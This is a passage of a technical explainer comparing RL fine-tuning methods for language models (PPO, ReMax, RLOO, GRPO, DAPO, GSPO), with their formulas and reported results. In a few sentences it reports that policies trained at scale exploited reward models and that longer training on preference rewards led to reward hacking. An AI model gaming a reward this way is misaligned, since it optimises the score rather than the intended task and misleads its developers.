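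When the greedy answer is wrong and scores 0, ReMax makes the same update as plain REINFORCE. Subtracting the greedy score helps more with a reward model. In the earlier example with scores of 11, 10, 10 and 10, subtracting a greedy score of 10 removes the offset. That may explain why Li and colleagues found that ReMax worked on the OPT-1.3B model while plain REINFORCE was ineffective. They attribute the failure to noisy gradients. Their proof that ReMax reduces this noise covers only one-token answers with two options, and even then the reduction does not hold when the greedy reward is 0.

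RLOO also makes better use of its samples than ReMax, because it trains on all $k$ answers, whereas ReMax uses the greedy answer only to compute the baseline.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic method that samples only one answer per prompt. It subtracts the average reward over the whole batch, typically 1,024 answers or more, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It has no value model but keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. The drawback is that the batch average doesn't account for the difficulty of each prompt. If the average is 0.6, a correct answer to the word problem gets +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6 before the division, however hard the problem is. For reasoning tasks, the paper proposes a second version that first subtracts the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, then normalizes over the batch. GRPO also compares answers to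 the same prompt, but divides by the standard deviation within that group.

### What the comparisons found

Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and averaged results over three random seeds. ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13. On 805 questions from another dataset, GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's 63.6 percent of the time. ReMax's answers were longer than PPO's on the dialogue data, at 178 tokens against 132, and length may have influenced GPT-4's choices.

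On four GPUs, PPO took 6.0 hours for one pass through the training data, and ReMax took 2.8. PPO only fitted into GPU memory when some of its data was moved to ordinary memory, which slows training. ReMax could run without this step, and then took 2.4 hours. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in the published version of *ReMax* that the method used about 46 percent less GPU memory than PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model.

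ReMax was faster than PPO because generating an answer took much less time than training on it. In each step, PPO took about 5 seconds to generate answers and about 53 to update its two networks, so ReMax saved time by generating twice as many answers and skipping one of the updates. With the timings from *Unlocking the Critic*, it would lose time, because generation took longer than updating the value model. Long reasoning makes generation slower, so a baseline that requires twice as many answers loses its speed advantage, although it still saves memory.

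Ahmadian and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. For each model and dataset, all the methods that use a reward model shared the same one. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. "Token-level policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or the importance ratio. It still trains a value model.

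| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The paper's headline claim is that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent. That claim refers to the token-level policy gradient, which still used a value model and led PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points in the table. Replacing the value model with a moving average and treating the whole answer as one action added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. Sampling four answers per prompt and using RLOO added another 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8. Most of the improvement on Llama therefore came while the value model was still in use. The results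 support removing the value model mainly because doing so did not reduce quality, while the multi-sample baseline brought a clear gain.

The team also compared how well RLOO and RAFT cope with a noisy reward and with a strong KL penalty. RAFT samples several answers and trains the policy to imitate the one with the highest reward. Random noise added to the rewards reduced RAFT's performance much more than RLOO's, because noise can change which answer ranks first and RAFT trains only on that answer. Under a strong KL penalty ($\beta$ of 0.25 or above), RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference model. Neither test included PPO, so they provide no evidence that RLOO is more robust than PPO. The team also did not study what happens when a policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

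### Was PPO given a fair chance?

PPO's result on Llama looks like a failed run. Its dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt, and the judge was told to choose the more helpful answer. A well-tuned PPO might not have collapsed to such short answers. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and three for RLOO. They used $10^{-6}$ for every method, so the extra attempt gave RLOO no direct advantage. But this was the lowest rate they tried, and PPO may have needed a lower one. Li and colleagues took PPO's algorithm-specific settings from earlier work instead of tuning them. If PPO needs more tuning than its rivals, that is a practical disadvantage, but it doesn't show which method is better once PPO is well tuned.

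Both studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters and tested them on short answers. A whole-answer reward applies a single number to perhaps 60 tokens in a dialogue reply, but to thousands in a long piece of reasoning, where identifying the useful steps matters more.

Hu and colleagues tested a harder task, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to solve competition mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. The version of REINFORCE++ that samples several answers per prompt reached an average accuracy of 24.1 percent, compared with 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. This lead over PPO is much smaller than the one Ahmadian and colleagues found on Llama, and Hu and colleagues were testing their own method. On general chat, their one-answer version scored 46.7, close to GRPO's 46.8 and ahead of ReMax at 45.1 and RLOO at 44.6. The choice among methods without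 a value model seems to matter little for general chat.

### Kimi k1.5 and useful wrong turns

Ahmadian and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which develops its own language models, but their experiments used only open models from elsewhere. Moonshot AI documented the approach in a production model. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, trained a reasoning model with a context of up to 128,000 tokens and no value model. For each problem the method samples $k$ answers and uses their average reward $\bar r$ as the baseline:

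$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[(r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \frac{\tau}{2}\nabla_\theta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The first term is REINFORCE with a group average, except that the answers may come from a slightly older policy. The second term, with strength $\tau$, keeps the policy close to the one that sampled the answers, as clipping does in PPO.

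The team says it left out the value model partly to make training more efficient. It also hypothesises that a value model could discourage useful exploration. An accurate value model would rate a mistaken step lower than a correct one, so training would discourage the mistake. But a policy that makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer has practised the trial and error that long reasoning requires. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces the entire sequence, including the mistake and its correction.

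In the running example's wrong answer, a multiplication error cut the predicted success rate from 0.60 to 0.05. Suppose the policy instead catches the error and finishes correctly. Step-by-step credit from an exact value model gives the error −0.55 and the recovery +0.95. Whole-answer training, with the true success rate as the baseline, gives both +0.75. For this one answer, the Kimi Team is right that only the value model penalizes the error.

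However, a prediction of 0.05 means that the policy recovers from such an error only once in twenty attempts. In the other nineteen, whole-answer training gives the error a weight of −0.25, so its average weight is −0.20. The average over everything the policy might write at that point is 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35, so the error falls 0.55 below the average, exactly the penalty the value model assigned. A weight shared by all the options at one point cancels out, so on average both methods discourage the error equally. An exact value model would change the noise in training but not its average direction, and it would even give this recovery more credit. The hypothesis could still hold because real training uses few samples and imperfect value models, but the general argument does not establish it.

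The Kimi Team did not test whether a value model would hurt training either. They compared their method with ReST, which trains a model to imitate good answers without penalizing bad ones, and found that their method learned from fewer samples. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 74.4 percent for OpenAI's o1. This result shows only that long reasoning can develop without a value model.

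*VinePPO* offers a different explanation for the success of simpler methods. In its experiments, value models often failed to identify which reasoning steps contributed to a correct answer. When the researchers assigned credit to steps more accurately, the policy reached higher test accuracy for the same training accuracy. On this account, PPO's value model predicts poorly, and a better one would be worth having.

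## How does GRPO work, and why did DeepSeek adopt it?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024, when it trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average, so it needs no value model. It keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for removing the value model.

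One reason is that removing PPO's value model saves memory and computation. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and the trainer has to store and update both. By the estimate quoted earlier, removing it cuts the memory for training a 7-billion-parameter policy from about 280 gigabytes to 154. Shao and colleagues do not report a measured saving.

The other reason is that it is hard to learn a value for every token from a single score at the end. GRPO doesn't predict values for partial answers and gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Shao and colleagues add that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

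### The objective

For each question $x$, the sampling policy $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ generates $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$. Training then maximizes the expected value of $(L_1 + \dots + L_G)/G$, where answer $i$ contributes

$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its token $t$, and $\hat D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. The part with the minimum is PPO's clipped objective. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of an answer, a choice that later researchers criticized for biasing answer length.

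The advantage comes from the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\text{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

In the running example, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

The correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table compares these values with those from plain mean subtraction, for this group and others.

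| Rewards | Mean subtracted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | +7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | +0.0075, −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

Within one group, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the size of the update. For the word problem, it makes the update 2.3 times as large. This factor varies between questions. It is 2 when half the answers are correct and grows as the question gets easier or harder. The division therefore changes how much each question counts relative to the others, which a different learning rate could not cancel.

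Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. This helps when scores are widely spread on some questions and bunched together on others. A drawback, shown in the third row, is that a difference of 0.01, which may be just reward model error, produces the same update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

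*DeepSeekMath* does not specify whether to use the population or sample standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by $G-1$, would give 1.5 and −0.5 in the example, but with the 64 answers per question that DeepSeek sampled, the two versions differ by less than 1 percent. Each answer's own reward is also part of its baseline, but in a group of 64 this shrinks the mean-subtracted advantage by only 1/64.

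As with RLOO, the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, which happens often when questions are hard and the reward is pass-or-fail. If the policy solves a question 1 percent of the time, the chance that a group contains no correct answer is 96 percent for a group of four, 85 percent for a group of 16, and 53 percent for a group of 64.

### The KL penalty moves into the loss

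InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracted a KL penalty from the reward of each token. In GRPO, that would mix the penalties into the group's mean and standard deviation. Shao and colleagues instead make the penalty a separate term in the loss, so the advantage depends only on the rewards. They estimate it as

$$\hat D_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

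PPO's penalty uses only the middle term, $-\log u$, whose average over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence. Adding $u - 1$ leaves this average unchanged, because the mean of $u$ is $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}} / \pi_\theta = \sum \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$, but it prevents negative estimates for single tokens. A token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model gets an estimate of 0.19, compared with 0.69 in PPO, and one that is half as likely gets 0.31, compared with −0.69.

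*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's later reasoning model, gives another reason for the move. PPO adds up the penalties over an answer, so it may implicitly penalize length. Suppose the logarithm averages 0.01 per token and $\beta$ is 0.02. A 1,000-token answer then loses 0.2 points of reward and a 10,000-token answer loses 2, more than the reward for being correct. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens, so it does not grow with length in this way. This matters for a model that has to learn to reason at length, but it is not a reason to drop the value model, since a developer can keep one and still put the penalty in the loss.

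### With one update, clipping does nothing

In the *DeepSeekMath* run, the policy made a single update after each round of sampling, so $\rho_{i,t} = 1$ for every token and clipping had no effect. The gradient of $\rho_{i,t}$ at this point is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient of the objective is the average, over the sampled answers, of

$$\nabla_\theta L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\big(A_i + \beta\,(u_{i,t}-1)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

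Shao and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. They assume one update per batch to simplify the analysis, but their main run also used one update per batch. Apart from the KL term and the averaging over tokens, the formula is REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline and a rescaled advantage. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO as a variant of PPO, which is true of the full objective, but GRPO as DeepSeek first ran it was closer to RLOO.

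The formula also shows how large the KL penalty is relative to the reward. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04. A token of the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and if the policy has doubled that token's probability relative to the reference model, the penalty reduces its weight only to 1.71. The penalty subtracts at most 0.04 when a token is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, but the amount it adds when the token is less likely has no limit. If the token is 100 times less likely, the penalty adds 3.96, more than twice the advantage. DeepSeek corrected this imbalance in 2025.

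### What DeepSeekMath tested

The policy started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to two standard tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). DeepSeek left out the other fine-tuning questions to see whether the gains would carry over to tests without training data at this stage. For each question the policy sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and a trained reward model scored them. Accuracy without tools, in percent, was:

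| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

The reinforcement-learning questions were in English, so the gains on the Chinese tests show that the improvement extended beyond the material used in that training.

To examine what kind of improvement this was, Shao and colleagues sampled $K$ answers to each test question and measured how often the most common answer was correct and how often at least one was. Training raised the first measure but not the second. GRPO therefore seems to have made the policy more consistent on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones. Shao and colleagues suspect that their choice of questions and their simple sampling method contributed to this result, so it may not hold for every GRPO run.

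Another experiment compared GRPO with simpler methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One of these, rejection sampling fine-tuning, trains the model only on its own correct answers. It worked significantly better when the answers came from the current policy instead of the original model, and the advantage appeared late in training, when the two differed more. GRPO did better than both versions, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its reinforcing and penalizing answers by different amounts.

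The online version of rejection sampling gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. Apart from how it averages over tokens, this is REINFORCE without a baseline. The result is therefore consistent with the argument that a baseline helps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the baseline's effect, because GRPO used a reward model while rejection sampling checked the final answer.

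The team also tried to recover some of the per-token credit that a value model provides. In this version, called process supervision, a reward model scores each step of the reasoning. GRPO normalizes these scores over all the steps in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. If an answer has three steps with normalized scores of +0.5, −1.0 and −0.8, the tokens of the first step get −1.3, those of the second −1.8 and those of the third −0.8. Process supervision outperformed a single score per answer, which suggests that giving every token in an answer the same credit hurts performance, at least when a reward model can score the steps.

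None of these experiments includes PPO. The paper's main table lists two other 7-billion-parameter models whose developers used PPO, Math-Shepherd and WizardMath-v1.1, and both scored 33.0 percent on MATH. But DeepSeekMath-Instruct had already reached 46.8 percent before any reinforcement learning, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the algorithms. *DeepSeekMath* provides good evidence that GRPO works, but none that it works better than PPO. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) nonetheless describes GRPO's performance as comparable to PPO's. DeepSeek first published a direct comparison in its work on R1.

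### From DeepSeekMath to R1

DeepSeek went on to use GRPO for its general-purpose models DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and then for its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the *Nature* version) describes two of the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without first being trained to imitate example answers. DeepSeek-R1 went through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters.

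| Setting | DeepSeekMath | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward model | Automatic checks of the answer and its format |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum answer length, in tokens | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Updates per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |
| KL weight $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 |

DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers became much longer.

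R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 minibatches of 512, so clipping can affect every minibatch after the first. For R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, however, *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clipping range of $\varepsilon = 10$, fifty times the usual 0.2. In the GRPO formula, this allows ratios from −9 to 11. Probability ratios are never negative, so the lower limit has no effect and clipping never stops training from making a token less likely. The upper limit can affect only tokens that started with a probability below 1/11. A token that started at 0.10 can reach a ratio of at most 10, whereas with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ its gradient would have disappeared at 0.12. DeepSeek says that a low setting cuts off the gradients of many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one risks instability.

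The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. This is probably shorthand, since the report discusses clipping in terms of tokens and DeepSeek's next description of GRPO uses token ratios again. A raw whole-answer ratio would also be hard to use on answers this long.

Besides lowering $\beta$, DeepSeek loosened the KL penalty by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, about 25 times in R1-Zero's training. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within each 400 updates, but did not penalize its total distance from the starting model. DeepSeek says that a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference model balances exploration against stability. *DeepSeekMath* had already experimented with updating the reference model, together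 with retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers.

R1's training also shows how much the same algorithm can do with different rewards. Its first reinforcement-learning stage concentrated on reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The second stage added general questions and trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. The scores before and after each stage were:

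| Test | Before first stage | After first stage | Before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred chat answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred chat answers) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

GRPO improved mathematical performance in the first stage and chat answers in the second. The second stage started from a model that was already strong at mathematics, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern fits Lambert's view that the data and the reward mostly determine the outcome. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

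### The comparison with PPO

The supplementary material of *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO directly, which *DeepSeekMath* did not. DeepSeek used each algorithm to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, on the MATH task. PPO's result depended on λ, its setting for generalized advantage estimation. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, which DeepSeek calls the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0.

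The size of this effect makes sense for long answers. With λ at 0.95, a change in the value model's prediction is weighted at only 0.6 percent in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. The final reward then has almost no direct influence on the early tokens, whose training signal comes mainly from the value model's intermediate predictions. With λ at 1, the value model serves only as a baseline. The comparison therefore suggests that PPO's weak result at 0.95 came largely from errors in the value model rather than from clipping or the rest of the algorithm. Ahmadian and colleagues had seen the same pattern on short dialogue answers.

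DeepSeek accepts that a well-tuned PPO can match GRPO, but prefers GRPO because PPO needs extra tuning and an extra model. Its test supports only this limited conclusion, because it covers one small model and one task. DeepSeek also varied only λ, so other changes might have improved PPO further. Hu and colleagues also found only a small difference between the two in their test on competition mathematics.

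The argument that GRPO saves computing resources is stronger, particularly for a model the size of R1. At 18 bytes per parameter, a value model with 671 billion parameters would need about 12,000 gigabytes of memory. GRPO does need several answers per question, but like RLOO it trains on all of them.

*DeepSeek-R1* also extends the 2024 argument that values are hard to learn. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor predictor of the final reward. This makes the value model's task harder but not impossible in principle, because an exact prediction already includes the policy's chance of recovering from a mistake. Whether a value model can learn to predict well enough to justify the extra memory and compute is an empirical question, and DeepSeek's test on a small model does not settle it for long reasoning.

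### What DeepSeek changed later

DeepSeek kept GRPO for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), whose post-training used more than 10 percent as much computation as pretraining, but changed several parts. The most visible change is that the advantage, now $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$, is no longer divided by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the running example return to +0.75 and −0.25. The report does not explain this change. DeepSeek kept the factor $1/|y_i|$ and the clipped token ratios.

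The new KL term repairs the imbalance in the old one. The 2024 estimate has the correct average, but its gradient does not, because a change in the weights also changes which tokens the policy samples, and the old term ignores this. DeepSeek now multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio, $\rho\,(u - \log u - 1)$. At the first update, where $\rho = 1$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\rho\,(u-\log u-1)\big] = \big[(u-\log u-1) + (1-u)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = -\log u\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

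which is the correct gradient for a sampled token. The weight that the penalty adds to a token's advantage changes accordingly, from $\beta(u-1)$ to $\beta \log u$:

| Reference probability divided by policy probability, $u$ | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99β | −4.6β |
| 0.5 | −0.5β | −0.69β |
| 2 | +1β | +0.69β |
| 100 | +99β | +4.6β |

The old penalty term pushed very strongly to raise the probability of tokens that the policy had made very unlikely, but only weakly to lower the probability of tokens that it had made more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates, which gradually degraded the policy's answers, to these large weights. DeepSeek also adjusts the strength of the penalty by domain, and found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

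The remaining changes deal with mismatches between the policy that generates answers and the one that learns from them, which come from repeated updates and from differences between the generation and training software. DeepSeek now drops a below-average answer from the reward term if the average log-probability of its tokens has fallen by more than a set threshold under the current policy. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it would drop a wrong answer whose tokens had each become 10 percent less likely, which is a fall of 0.105. It keeps above-average answers no matter how much their probabilities have changed. The reasoning is that a policy learns most from its own mistakes, but mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it.

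Another problem with mixture-of-experts models is that the generation and training software may send the same token through different sub-networks. DeepSeek records the route each token took during generation and makes training use the same route. It calls this step crucial for stability and has used it since the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3.

A similar fix applies when the sampler excludes very unlikely tokens. If the remaining tokens hold 90 percent of the probability, a token with a probability of 0.10 has a 0.111 chance of being sampled. The training software would then compute a ratio of 0.9 before any update. DeepSeek now applies the same exclusions in training, which brings the ratio back to 1. DeepSeek reports that these measures improved stability but gives no measurements, so their separate effects are unknown.

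*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) moves GRPO to an earlier stage, where it trains specialist models that the final model then learns from. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. It then combines the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The loss for this step is a KL divergence of the same form as the penalty in reinforcement learning, with a specialist in place of the reference model.

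## What failed in GRPO, and why did Qwen correct whole sequences instead of tokens?

Other teams found DeepSeek's results with GRPO hard to reproduce. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an initial GRPO run on the base model Qwen2.5-32B that reached 30 percent on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 percent DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. During the DAPO team's run, the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical.

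Alibaba's Qwen team had worse trouble with very large models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO training could collapse permanently, and that returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping range, the answer length or the questions did not rescue it. Researchers blamed different parts of GRPO's formula for these failures: its two divisions, its clipping range and its importance ratio.

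### Dividing by length and by the standard deviation

GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this distorts how training treats answers of different lengths. If two wrong answers from the running example each have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, GRPO gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058. The policy gradient derived earlier would give every token in both answers a weight of −0.58.

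Dividing by length therefore has the same effect as dividing the answer's advantage by its length. Each token of a wrong answer is penalised a tenth as much if the answer is ten times as long, and each token of a correct answer is reinforced more if the answer is short. Training therefore favours shorter answers when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong.

Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Self-reflection was more common in R1-Zero's answers, but it did not necessarily make them more accurate.

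Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation because it makes very easy and very hard questions count more, which they call a difficulty bias. In the earlier toy model, where one weight controls the success rate $p$, a question's average gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without the division and, for large groups, to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. Without the division, a question that the policy solves 10 percent of the time has 36 percent of the average gradient of one it solves half the time. The division raises that to 60 percent, but questions of medium difficulty still count most.

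*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation of 6,000 such questions, with difficulties drawn from a real dataset and eight answers per group. Questions with a success rate below 10 percent or above 90 percent accounted for 17.0 percent of the gradient under GRPO and 14.3 percent without the division. This reweighting was modest, and it sped up progress on the hardest questions. But each simulated question had its own weight, whereas all the questions in a real run compete for the same network.

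The word "bias" is also debatable. Dividing the gradient of a question's success rate $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises whenever $p$ does. Training is still meant to raise the success rate on every question, but it gives more weight to gains on very hard and very easy questions than a plain average would.

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In the code, a constant such as the maximum answer length replaces the actual length. The result is PPO's clipped objective with the group average as the baseline. Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor.

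They compared the two versions by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 or 0. Answers grew longer under both versions while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, GRPO's answers tended to keep growing, but Dr. GRPO's did not. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was no lower. Dr. GRPO removed both divisions together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, but GRPO's longer wrong answers are consistent with the length argument. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports a related result from a simpler fine-tuning method, in which training on correct and incorrect answers together produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone.

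The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text fills a context of the same fixed length. Studies that used these implementations may therefore have attributed growth in answer length to PPO when it came partly from the code.

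### DAPO's four repairs

DAPO keeps GRPO's group advantages, including the division by the standard deviation. It drops the KL penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The other changes address problems ByteDance saw in its first run.

ByteDance raised the upper clipping limit to counter the fall in entropy. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains the rare tokens that might start a new line of reasoning. In ByteDance's runs, the tokens that hit this limit had an average probability below 0.2.

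DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because a looser lower limit would let training push some tokens' probabilities towards zero. With the higher upper limit, the rare token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and to about 0.12 over ten batches instead of 0.06.

ByteDance also changed the sampling. The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all receive the same reward, and all-correct groups became more common as the policy improved. DAPO discards such groups and continues sampling until the batch contains only questions with both correct and incorrect answers.

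To correct the length bias, DAPO divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by the length of each answer, so every token counts equally. ByteDance had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO penalized too weakly.

The last fix is for answers that hit the length limit. Marking a cut-off answer as wrong can penalize sound reasoning just for being long. ByteDance first excluded these answers from the loss, then later added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, before an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 for its length.

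ByteDance added the changes one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out cut-off answers | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + discarding uniform groups (full DAPO) | 50 |

Each gain may depend on the changes made before it, so the table can't be used to rank them. The rise from 30 to 50 is good evidence that the changes work in combination. The lead over DeepSeek's 47 is much weaker evidence, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and 3 points is about one problem.

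DAPO also needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, but discarding groups requires more samples per step, so it did not necessarily halve the computation. ByteDance says the extra samples add little delay because the longest answers usually determine how long sampling takes. ByteDance later reused several of these repairs in VAPO.

### One ratio for the whole answer

Qwen's GSPO, published in July 2025, changes the importance ratio. GRPO computes one ratio per token to correct for answers generated by an earlier version of the policy.

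Zheng and colleagues argue that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples from the old distribution, but GRPO has only one sampled token at each position in an answer. They say that token's importance ratio therefore cannot correct the distribution and instead adds noise, which builds up over a long answer and which clipping makes worse. They conclude that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does.

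GSPO computes one ratio per answer:

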